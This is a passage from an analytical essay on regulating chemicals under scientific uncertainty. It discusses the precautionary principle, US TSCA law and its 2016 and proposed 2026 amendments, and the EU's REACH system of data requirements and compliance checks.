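A third approach starts from *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. A regulator with the same preference might estimate a range for the probability of hazard and act on the worst figure in it. The main objection is that no single belief about the second urn can justify preferring the first for both colours. Preferring the first for red implies a belief that the second has fewer than 50 red balls, while preferring it for black implies a belief that the second has more than 50. People with this preference answer that they are reacting to poor information and have no belief about the mixture. The preference also favours whatever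 is familiar, so it could lead a regulator to keep a chemical with a known 10% chance of being hazardous instead of a replacement whose chance is somewhere between 2% and 15%.

Scholars disagree about how often regulators need such rules. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, holds that people are almost never completely ignorant, since they can usually judge that one outcome is more likely than another. Zeiger and Margolin's random sample, for example, gives regulators at least a starting estimate of how likely an untested chemical in commerce is to be a mutagen. Hansson warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls the tuxedo fallacy, of treating real uncertainty as if it came with reliable odds and so overestimating one's control. His warning applies more strongly to a new kind of hazard, because nobody has a comparable group of tested products.

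### The precautionary principle

Most political argument about missing evidence refers to the *precautionary principle*, which some documents state much more strongly than others. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out a threshold of 100% in the formula but doesn't set a lower one, so a government could comply using 5% or 20%.

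In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which organised the meeting, gives their statement. It covers any activity that raises threats of harm, whether or not the harm would be serious, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It sets no standard of proof. A negative finding in the worked example is enough if the proponent must show that the probability of hazard is below 5%, but no test could ever be enough if the proponent must rule out harm altogether.

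Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but thinks it is close to a truism, since no sensible society waits for certainty before acting. But he also cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Because that many people reject the principle, it is still worth writing into a treaty.

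He criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he reads as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some such risk. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the lower limit would cost more than $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives. But the head of the EPA said that such costs had already forced some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic in them. So the strong principle would forbid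 both the old limit and the new one.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time. They notice the losses from a new product (L in the formula) more than the benefits they never receive (B), and they tend to assume that nature is safe.

Some defenders reply that Sunstein has picked an extreme version of the principle. Noah Sachs, a law professor, defends a strong version that mainly shifts the burden of proof about safety. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, he says that it requires firms to research the risks of their products before harm occurs, and that it neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. This answers the charge of paralysis if a good study can meet the standard of proof. But somebody still has to choose that standard, which requires comparing B with L.

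Others would apply the principle only when the evidence of danger passes some minimum. Steel thinks this fails, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may pass the same minimum. He also rejects the suggestion that people applying the principle should consider only the danger at hand. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery as a precaution against infection should still think about resistant bacteria.

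Steel's solution has three parts. The first is the weak principle, which he treats as a rule for choosing decision procedures. It says that no one should use a procedure that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The second is a template for producing particular versions of the principle, with blanks for how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. The third is proportionality, which has two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

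The consistency requirement answers Sunstein's objection. The rule "if an activity might cause serious harm, ban it" would ban both nuclear power and the coal plants that would replace it, so the requirement rules it out. We then adjust the rule's terms, such as how serious the harm must be, until it recommends only one side. In his discussion of climate change, Steel requires the possible harm to be catastrophic. He counts warming as catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would lower the world's economic output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't consider catastrophic. This version therefore recommends the tax and gives no reason to reject it.

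The reply works where one danger is clearly worse or better supported than the other. Where the dangers are similar, there may be no version that passes, and Steel accepts that the principle then can't justify an action. This makes the principle coherent, but the hardest trade-offs in Sunstein's list, such as arsenic, may need some other method. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Steel never defines "catastrophic", although the climate example depends on it. He also suspects that Steel counts harms two or three times, because Steel wants caution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the rule itself.

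Stefánsson raises a more technical problem. Under a principle that allows some trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary benefits, a regulator has to ignore some small risks. If the regulator ignores small differences in risk, they may accept a slightly riskier policy for a modest benefit, then a slightly riskier one than that, and so on, until the last policy is so much riskier than the first that the principle ranks the first policy higher, making the preferences circular. If the regulator instead ignores any risk below a fixed level, a hundred products may each pass separately although together they pose a risk that the principle would forbid. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess every product at once. Stefánsson proves versions of both results under explicitly stated conditions. Defenders of the principle can reject one of the conditions, as Steel does, but they then have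 to accept the consequences of doing so.

### Acting too late and acting needlessly

Asbestos is the standard example of acting too late. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The European Environment Agency included asbestos in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of cases in which governments had warnings and waited. Even Sunstein recommends the collection, and says it shows governments responding too slowly to real risks.

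Critics of precaution often cite saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977 the US Congress required a warning label on foods containing it, after studies had found bladder tumours in rats. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The warning was a false alarm, but the product stayed on sale throughout. Steel examined cases that critics had cited as examples of excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, and that where they had, the rules were mostly narrow, cheap and easy to reverse.

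He concludes that governments are biased towards delay, because the gains from a product are usually immediate and go to influential people, while the harms are uncertain or far away. With new medicines, the bias may run the other way. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect public blame, but few people learn that an earlier approval would have saved them. Sunstein calls this cost the drug lag, and it is a reason for B to include patients who go without treatment.

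The European collection can't show how often governments wait too long, because its editors chose cases where the danger turned out to be real. Steel's check on the critics' examples helps, but the critics also chose those examples by their outcomes. A fair count would start with a list of warnings made at the time, including those that came to nothing, and record what governments did about each one and what happened.

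## United States chemical law: sold unless shown to be harmful

When the US Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it let companies keep selling the industrial chemicals already on the market, even though no regulator had reviewed them. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to test them or show that they were safe. One was MCHM, which later leaked into the Elk River. Exempting existing products from the rules for new ones is called *grandfathering*.

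The EPA could require tests of these chemicals, but only by issuing a formal rule. It first had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. Showing a possible risk was hard without the tests the EPA wanted to order. The finding about quantity and exposure required no evidence of harm, but companies held much of the exposure data, and the EPA sometimes needed a separate rule to get it.

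By 2006 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, about 0.3%. Stephenson reported this in *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Effectiveness of EPA's Chemical Review Program* (2006), his testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA officials told the GAO that finishing a rule took 2 to 10 years. Industry representatives replied that the EPA already had enough authority, because it could make companies hand over their data and then decide whether to order more tests. The officials considered this two-step process slow and expensive.

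Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any test data they had, but they did not have to test the chemical. About 85% of these notices contained no health or safety tests, according to *Options for Enhancing the Effectiveness of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Stephenson, 2009). The EPA estimated a new chemical's dangers from tests on similar ones. Production could begin if the agency did nothing within the 90 days. Even so, by 2006 its reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals.

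### Corrosion Proof Fittings

Good evidence of harm was not always enough to restrict a chemical. The EPA had to show that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk, support its rule with "substantial evidence", and choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, it issued a rule phasing out almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule.

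The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected that the EPA had not properly costed the options between a ban and doing nothing, and had not adequately considered whether the substitutes might be harmful too. They also thought some of the bans would cost far too much for each life saved.

The EPA therefore had both the burden of production for existing chemicals, because nobody else had to supply the evidence, and the burden of persuasion, because a chemical stayed on sale if the evidence didn't settle whether it was harmful. Between 1976 and Stephenson's testimony in 2009, the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the law, none of them after the 1991 decision.

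### Why a company might prefer not to know

An untested chemical was already legal, so a test that found no harm gave its maker no new permission. A bad result could lead to lawsuits or restrictions. TSCA required companies to report any data that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they generally had no standing duty to report a clean result.

Testing a product that would otherwise be sold untested can prevent harm to other people, but the company pays for the test and loses sales if the result is bad. It benefits from preventing the harm only if it would have had to pay for that harm.

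In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that the courts also reward ignorance. People who sue over an illness have to prove that the product can cause it, which usually takes scientific studies. If neither the manufacturer nor anyone else has done any, the claim will probably fail. Wagner proposed that in some cases where the manufacturer had skipped basic tests, courts should presume that the product caused the illness and let the manufacturer try to prove otherwise. John Applegate and Katherine Baer made a related argument about TSCA in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (2006), a paper from the Center for Progressive Reform, a network of scholars who favour stronger regulation. They argued that manufacturers should be required to supply basic data.

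The threat of lawsuits can also give manufacturers a reason to test their products. Since the asbestos cases of the 1970s, US courts have often expected a manufacturer to test its product and to know what an expert would know about it. Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, had little research on their long-term effects when thousands of women sued it in the early 1990s. It filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Later studies did not find that the implants caused the immune diseases alleged in many of the claims, so good studies done earlier might have helped the company avoid bankruptcy.

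Reputation can matter too. A careful buyer should pay more for a product that tested negative than for one that just has no bad report, but buyers can do that only if they know which products have been tested. People can also be exposed to a chemical they didn't buy, as those who drank from the Elk River were to MCHM.

Liability and reputation probably work best for familiar brands and for injuries that appear quickly. They are much weaker when a cancer appears twenty years after exposure to an ingredient the patient has never heard of. If they were generally enough to make companies test their chemicals, the most widely used ones would have had basic test data by the 1990s.

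The EPA's *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study* (1998) covered nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It searched for public results from six basic kinds of test, covering such effects as mutations and harm to reproduction. It found none for 43% of the chemicals and a full set for only 7%. The full set of tests cost about $200,000 per chemical. The study counted only public data, so some companies may have had unpublished results.

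The EPA responded with a voluntary scheme, the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked companies to "sponsor" about 2,800 of these chemicals by providing basic data. Companies agreed to sponsor most of them, far more than the EPA had covered by issuing rules. But sponsors could use existing studies or computer models instead of new tests, and in 2006 more than 200 chemicals still had no sponsor. Stephenson noted that the EPA had not yet adopted a method for deciding which chemicals needed further assessment. If the data suggested danger, the EPA would still have to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting a chemical.

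### What changed in 2016

In June 2016 President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) calls it the first major reform of TSCA since 1976. The council, the chemical industry's main lobby group, had helped to negotiate the act.

The EPA can now require tests by order, without spending years on a rule, when it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It still has to justify the order. In March 2022 it ordered a test of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial chemical, and the Vinyl Institute, a trade group, sued. A court cancelled the order because the EPA had relied partly on material it had not made public, according to JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order*. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026)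 says the EPA had issued no test order since October 2024.

The larger change was for new chemicals. A company can no longer start production just because 90 days have passed. The EPA must first make an explicit finding about the chemical, which determines what happens next.

| The EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict or ban it |
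| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or there is too little information to evaluate it | The EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits it as far as necessary, and can require tests |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Production can begin |

The EPA must also issue an order if a company plans to make large quantities of a chemical and exposure may be substantial.

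This default is precautionary, but milder than that of REACH, which requires safety data before sale. US companies still don't have to test a chemical before submitting it to the EPA. If there is too little information, the EPA can let them sell it under limits, such as a cap on releases into water.

Congress changed less for existing chemicals. It removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule, and told the EPA to select chemicals for review and evaluate their risks without considering cost. But the chemicals stay on sale during the review, and the EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk before restricting them. The process is slow. Under a court settlement, the EPA has to finish eleven evaluations in 2026, and by late June it had finished one. It completed its evaluation of HBCD, a flame retardant, in September 2020. The law gave it one year to propose restrictions, but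 Beveridge & Diamond reported that the EPA expected to propose them in September 2026, five years late.

Courts can also overturn the EPA's rules. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule was based. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the court held that substantial evidence did not support the EPA's analysis, and that the EPA cannot dismiss information in its record without a strong justification. The EPA failed to meet its burden of persuasion even though methylene chloride has been studied for decades.

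The same standard can also count against leaving a chemical unregulated. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate some sources of exposure. That case concerned a part of the law that requires the EPA to restrict certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The law has no such requirement for most grandfathered chemicals.

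### How sure is "not likely"?

The law doesn't specify how much certainty "not likely" requires, and its categories overlap. The untested product in the worked example has a 10% chance of being hazardous, so in ordinary English it is "not likely" to be hazardous, but it also "may" be. The EPA has to decide whether to clear such a chemical or restrict it.

The EPA usually restricts new chemicals. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist, told a Senate committee that about 85% of the agency's decisions on new chemicals since 2016 had included restrictions (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026). Engler now works for Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, and was speaking for an industry coalition. He said that the EPA clears a chemical only if its hazards to both health and the environment are low, because otherwise "somebody could" use it dangerously.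 Figures from Beveridge & Diamond fit his account, showing that in roughly the first half of 2026 the EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms.

One of Engler's examples is a biodegradable laundry ingredient that might harm fish. Using the EPA's worst-case models, his firm calculated that exceeding the EPA's level of concern at the known factory would take seven times the ingredient's annual production, but the EPA still restricted it. Engler wants Congress to make clear that the EPA does not need to be certain that no risk will ever occur.

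He also said that companies now avoid testing, because good data neither shorten the review nor prevent a restriction unless they show that the hazard is low. If he is right, a company still gains little from a clean test. Under the old law its chemical was already legal without one, and now the EPA will probably restrict the chemical anyway.

According to Engler, EPA officials explained their caution by saying that once a chemical is on the official list, "anybody can use it for anything". A hazardous chemical can pose little risk because the first company handles it carefully, and a restriction makes later users take similar care.

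In the threshold formula, withholding a safe product loses its whole benefit, B. Requiring workers to wear gloves may lose only a small part of B, so the rule is justified at a much lower probability of hazard. But Engler argues that even mild restrictions can keep a chemical off the market in practice. Customers fear inspections and fines of nearly $50,000 a day for missing records, so they buy an older chemical that has no restrictions, even if it is more toxic.

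He supports this by noting that companies reported starting commercial production or import of 364 new chemicals in 2015 but only 42 in 2025. Restrictions may not explain all of this fall, because reviews have also become slower, and for most companies the fee for submitting a chemical has risen from $2,500 to $37,000. The EPA is supposed to finish a review in 90 days, but it had a backlog of 571 submissions on June 1, 2026. Most new chemicals must stay off the market while they wait, even though the older chemicals they might replace remain on sale.

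### The bills of 2026

Republicans in both chambers of Congress drafted changes to the law in early 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), a discussion draft from January, would generally require the EPA to find that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not" to occur before restricting a new chemical.

Under the draft, too little information alone would no longer be enough for the EPA to issue an order. The EPA would also have to find either that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not, or that the company would make large quantities and exposure might be substantial. Even then, the draft would allow an order ("may"), while current law requires one ("shall").

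For a chemical made in small quantities, the EPA would therefore have to find both that it lacked the information to evaluate the chemical and that harm was more likely than not, which it could rarely do. The wording is also odd, because a risk already includes a probability, and it isn't clear what it means for one to "occur". If the wording means a 50% probability that the chemical is hazardous, the untested product in the worked example falls far short, as does a randomly chosen chemical in Zeiger and Margolin's test for mutations. The threshold formula gives 50% only if L equals B, meaning that selling a hazardous product does as much damage as withholding a safe one.

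Under the draft, many untested chemicals could thus again be sold unless shown to be harmful. The draft would also make it harder for the EPA to order tests, and would give the least weight to information from models, which is often the main evidence about a new chemical. If a regulator in another wealthy country had approved a chemical, the EPA would have to presume that the approved uses were safe when deciding whether to exempt the chemical from review.

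The Environmental Defense Fund's *Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) objects that the bill would let more chemicals reach the market without a proper safety review. That criticism is fair for chemicals with little data, but less persuasive for Engler's laundry ingredient, because the EPA had reviewed it and modelled its risk.

The Senate's draft, published in February, is narrower. It concentrates on new chemicals and would extend the EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). It would also change a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" to one that it "is not likely to present" such a risk, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026). The current law exempts a chemical from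 full review if it "will not present" such a risk, so weaker wording there would let more chemicals skip that review.

Campaign groups made that complaint in a letter to the Senate committee, published by Toxic-Free Future (2026). They said the bill would exempt many more chemicals without notice to the public, and would stop the EPA from acting unless a risk was "more likely than not". They also answered the argument that faster approvals would bring safer substitutes, pointing out that approving a substitute doesn't remove the riskier chemical from the market. Engler would reply that restricting the substitute doesn't remove that chemical either.

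Neither draft had been formally introduced by late June. The EPA's authority to collect fees, which pay for about a quarter of its new-chemicals programme, was due to expire on September 30. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Aidala (2026) wrote on November 12 in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to TSCA.

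The courts haven't settled the meaning of "not likely" either. Environmental groups and a union challenged the EPA's 2024 rule on reviewing new chemicals, and the Ninth Circuit rejected all three petitions on August 26, 2026, in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The environmental groups wanted the EPA to deny exemptions to every toxic chemical that persists and builds up in living things, but the court let the EPA continue to decide case by case. The union complained that the EPA had not properly answered its comments. Two weeks before the ruling, two groups asked the same court to review the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, according to *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026).

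## REACH: no sale without safety data

Congress let companies keep selling old chemicals untested. Thirty years later, the European Union required chemical companies to supply safety data for both old and new chemicals or stop selling them. The rule is Article 5, headed "No data, no market", of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH. Under it, substances "shall not be manufactured in the Community or placed on the market" without prior registration, "where this is required". Because the ban covers manufacture as well as sale, a company can't avoid it by making an unregistered chemical in Europe and exporting it.

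The words "where this is required" allow many exemptions. A company needn't register a chemical if it makes or imports less than one tonne of it a year. Medicines and food additives come under other laws. Polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, are exempt, although companies generally have to register the smaller molecules used to make them. A company can also use an unregistered chemical for research and development for five years if it first notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system.

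### From one tonne to a thousand

Suppose a company invents a solvent and sells half a tonne of it in the first year. REACH does not require the company to register it. Once sales reach one tonne a year, the company has to register the solvent with ECHA, and it has to provide more safety information as the quantity grows.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main information about hazards |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, and short tests for such effects as skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, and harm to water fleas and algae |
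| 10 to 100 | All of the above, plus a 28-day animal study, a first screening for harm to reproduction and a test on fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | All of the above, plus proposals for longer studies, such as a 90-day animal study and a study of effects on the unborn |
| 1,000 or more | All of the above, plus proposals for further studies, such as a fuller one on reproduction |

At 10 tonnes or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report. If its data show that the solvent is hazardous, the company must estimate in the report how much of it people and the environment will be exposed to in each use, and apply measures that control the risk.

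The European Union chose tonnage as a rough stand-in for exposure because a regulator can more easily find out how much of a chemical a company makes than who is exposed to it. But it counts each company's tonnage separately, so ten importers who each bring in 900 kilograms a year can put nine tonnes on the market without any of them having to register it.

In the two highest bands, a company can register by proposing the longer studies instead of submitting their results. ECHA reviews each proposal before testing begins, to prevent needless tests on animals, and the solvent can be on sale during both the review and the study. Six years after the Elk River spill, a rat study found malformations from MCHM. Companies must propose this kind of study at 100 tonnes. So even under REACH, a solvent's effects on the unborn may remain unassessed for some years after its sales pass 100 tonnes. The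 same rule applies whether the harm would stop when sales stop or be permanent.

REACH does not routinely require two-year cancer studies in any tonnage band. ECHA can require one at 1,000 tonnes or more, but only if exposure is widespread or long-lasting and other tests have already given a warning, such as signs of mutation. A chemical can therefore have a complete file and, like MCHM, never have been tested for cancer in animals.

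### One file for many companies

REACH requires companies that make the same solvent to share their hazard data. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the studies for all of them. The others each submit their own identity, quantities and uses, and usually pay towards the studies. A company that arrives later has to ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the chemical, and needs the owners' permission to rely on their studies. ECHA handled 5,131 such inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

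Sharing test data spreads the cost and avoids repeating animal tests. It also deals with a problem in unregulated markets, where the first company to test a common chemical pays for knowledge that its competitors get free.

A company can opt out and file its own data if joining would cost too much, reveal commercial secrets, or commit it to studies it thinks the lead registrant chose badly. It only has to explain why. The explanation may be honest, but opting out also lets a company submit a cheaper dossier. ECHA found deficiencies in nearly all the separately filed dossiers it checked, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

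### Chemicals that were already on sale

REACH grandfathered existing chemicals too, but with end dates. Companies that had pre-registered a chemical could go on selling it until one of three deadlines:

- By 1 December 2010 they had to register chemicals made or imported in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more. The same date applied from 100 tonnes to chemicals known to be very toxic to water life, and from one tonne to those already classed as causing cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction.
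- By 1 June 2013 they had to register everything else from 100 tonnes.
- By 1 June 2018 they had to register the rest, down to one tonne.

Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* put the total at nearly 90,000 registrations. Many chemicals have several, one for each company.

The order made sense for a regulator with limited staff, since the chemicals with the most exposure or the clearest dangers came first. But the chemicals people knew least about, those sold in small volumes with no record of harm, stayed on the market longest without data, and many never had to undergo the basic tests. An old chemical in the 1 to 10 tonne band needs new toxicity data only if it meets certain criteria, such as a prediction that it may cause cancer. Otherwise the company supplies the chemical's physical properties and any other information it already has. Skipping the tests when there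 is no warning sign is defensible if the predictions are good and exposure is low, but it means that some chemicals can be sold without basic toxicity data, despite the principle of "no data, no market".

### What ECHA checks before a sale, and after

Once the company submits its file, called a dossier, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete. The European Union expressly excluded any judgement of "the quality or the adequacy of any data" from this check. Software does most of the checking. Staff check the parts that software can't, as they did for 31% of submissions in 2025, but ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) confirms that they don't assess quality either. If ECHA raises no objection within the three weeks, the company may start production.

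Like the old TSCA, REACH lets production begin if the regulator stays silent. Most TSCA notices contained no safety tests, but a REACH dossier must have something in every required field.

A complete dossier gets a registration number. In 2025 ECHA issued 13,600 positive decisions on registrations and updates. It issued 151 negative ones, to companies that had left out data or hadn't paid the fee. A company that filled a field with a poor study, or with a weak argument for not doing one, would be registered just like a competitor that had paid for a good study.

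ECHA judges the content of a dossier only if it later selects that dossier for a *compliance check*. Suppose it selects the solvent's dossier and finds that the reproduction study is missing and the company's reason for omitting it is invalid. ECHA can draft a decision requiring the study within 12 months. The company may comment, and the member states' authorities must agree unanimously before the decision becomes final.

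At this stage, where REACH specifies exactly what information is due, ECHA's appeal body doesn't let a company argue that asking for it is disproportionate (Andrew Fasey and Luca Bolzonello, *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal*, 2020). ECHA only has to establish that there is a data gap, whereas the EPA usually had to find some sign of danger before it could order a test.

But REACH lets the company replace the study with a justified "adaptation", such as a prediction from a similar chemical, which ECHA must also assess. A European court held in one case that ECHA must formally assess anything a company sends in reply, unless it is so plainly unreasonable as to be an abuse. If ECHA rejects the reply, it tells the authorities in the company's home country, who decide on penalties. Fasey and Bolzonello thought that penalties should stop companies from sending in one slightly improved excuse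 after another, "provided that sanctions are actually imposed".

The solvent stays on sale throughout. In May 2019, when German campaigners were publicising the failings of registered dossiers, ECHA (2019) stated that it "does not have the legal mandate to revoke market access" because of a compliance check. This means it can't cancel a registration because the safety data are bad. It can cancel registrations for some other reasons, and in 2025 it issued 206 such decisions, some of them for companies that no longer existed.

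REACH gives companies a reason to test, but a weaker one than its slogan suggests. A company gets market access under Article 5 when it registers, before anyone has checked the quality of its work. After that, it has to weigh the cost of a long animal study against the chance that ECHA will pick its dossier to check and that a national authority will then impose a serious penalty. An honest company may well do the study anyway.

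Dossiers also go out of date. Companies must update them when they learn of new risks or change how much of the substance they make. Yet an inspection project found that 55% of companies had no system for doing so, according to ECHA's 2021 five-year report, as cited by Food Packaging Forum. Companies that joined a shared registration have little incentive to keep paying for updates once they have their registration number.

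### Who has to prove what

ECHA often says that REACH puts the burden of proof on industry. That is right about the burden of production, since the company has to supply the evidence and pay for it. The European Union bases the law on the principle that manufacturers, importers and users must ensure that their chemicals do not harm health or the environment, and says that the precautionary principle "underpins" the law.

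The burden of persuasion falls mostly on the authorities that want to restrict a chemical. Article 68 allows a restriction only when there is "an unacceptable risk" that needs action across the whole European Union, and the decision has to take economic and social effects into account. National authorities or ECHA prepare the proposal, which "must demonstrate" a risk, according to HSA, Ireland's health and safety regulator. Two committees then give opinions, one on the risk and one on the economics, before the European Commission decides.

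If the solvent's tests are ambiguous, the company has done its duty and the solvent stays on sale. REACH's default is precautionary when data are missing but, for most chemicals, evidentiary when data are inconclusive.

The one large exception is *authorisation*, where the company bears the burden of persuasion. To continue a use of a chemical on a special list, a company must apply and show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. But the list is for "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens, so authorities must first establish that a chemical is hazardous. The candidate list, from which the Commission chooses the chemicals that need authorisation, had 251 entries at the end of 2025. By March 2019 the Commission had granted 185 authorisations and had not refused any eligible request.

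Safety data can reduce harm even if no authority acts on them. A company that finds its solvent irritates the lungs has to say so on the label and tell its customers how to handle the solvent safely. Workers may then wear masks years before anyone proposes a restriction. This benefit depends on sound data, and data quality has been REACH's biggest problem.

### How many dossiers fall short

In the best-known audit, Germany's environment agency and Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed 1,814 dossiers for chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, the group with the most demanding requirements. For each important type of hazard, reviewers followed a fixed series of questions and classed the dossier's data as compliant, non-compliant or "complex". Data were complex if the company had replaced or left out the standard test and reviewers couldn't quickly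 tell whether it was entitled to. Follow-up projects looked more closely at companies' justifications for not doing the standard tests, at the quality of the environmental data, and at dossiers in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

The German reviewers did not pick dossiers because they looked suspicious, so their results are a better guide to high-volume chemicals in general than ECHA's own checks are. The results are less informative about small-volume chemicals, whose dossiers have to cover fewer tests and so have fewer chances for errors.

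*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) cites the German work and ECHA's reports as evidence that a significant number of dossiers were probably non-compliant, and that this was hampering the law's aims. It raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach that figure for chemicals at or above 100 tonnes, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest.

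By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations for compliance, covering 2,380 chemicals. According to ChemRadar, that is 23.5% of all dossiers. ECHA had checked more than 30% of the chemicals registered above 100 tonnes before 2019. Over three quarters of dossiers have had no compliance check, so their registration numbers show only that the fields were filled in.

In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks, 190 of them full and 24 limited to particular points. It reported adopting 208 final decisions on compliance checks that year. Many of those decisions must have come from checks that began in 2024 or before, because ECHA counts a check as finished when it sends the company a draft decision or finds that none is needed, and the final decision comes later, often in another year. Dividing 208 by 214 gives 97%, but this is not the share of dossiers that failed.

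Failure rates can be calculated for some earlier years. In 2016, 183 new checks led to 168 requests for more information, or about 92%, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018, ECHA found important safety information missing in 211 of 286 checks, or 74%. ECHA looks for deficient dossiers to check, so neither percentage can be applied to the whole system. In 2024, its checks concentrated on dossiers that might have data gaps, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

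Checking only suspect dossiers can greatly overstate how many are deficient. Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers have a serious gap, and ECHA first runs a computer screening that flags 80% of the deficient dossiers (240) and 5% of the sound ones (35). If ECHA checks only those 275, it will report that 87% failed, although the true rate is 30%. The same effect inflated the share of mutagens in the EPA's Gene-Tox database. Choosing dossiers this way is sensible for an agency that wants to find gaps, but the results don't show how common gaps are among all dossiers. For the same reason, the fall from 92% to 74% could mean that dossiers had improved or only that ECHA had changed how it chose them.

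Since leaving the EU, Britain has run its own copy of REACH under the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). By the end of 2025 HSE had checked 51 of the 116 dossiers it had received for chemicals that were new to the system, and had asked for more data on 11 of the 51, or 22%, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. But 40 of the 51 were in the lowest tonnage band, where companies have to provide the least test data. In the band from 10 to 100 tonnes, HSE asked for more data on three of eight dossiers. The British rate can't be applied to Europe's high-volume chemicals, but it does suggest that 92% is a poor estimate for dossiers as a whole.

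Checking a random sample of a few hundred European dossiers in full would settle the matter. ECHA would have to spend staff time on files that are probably fine, which is presumably why it prefers to check files it suspects have problems.

### Imports, and Britain's empty dossiers

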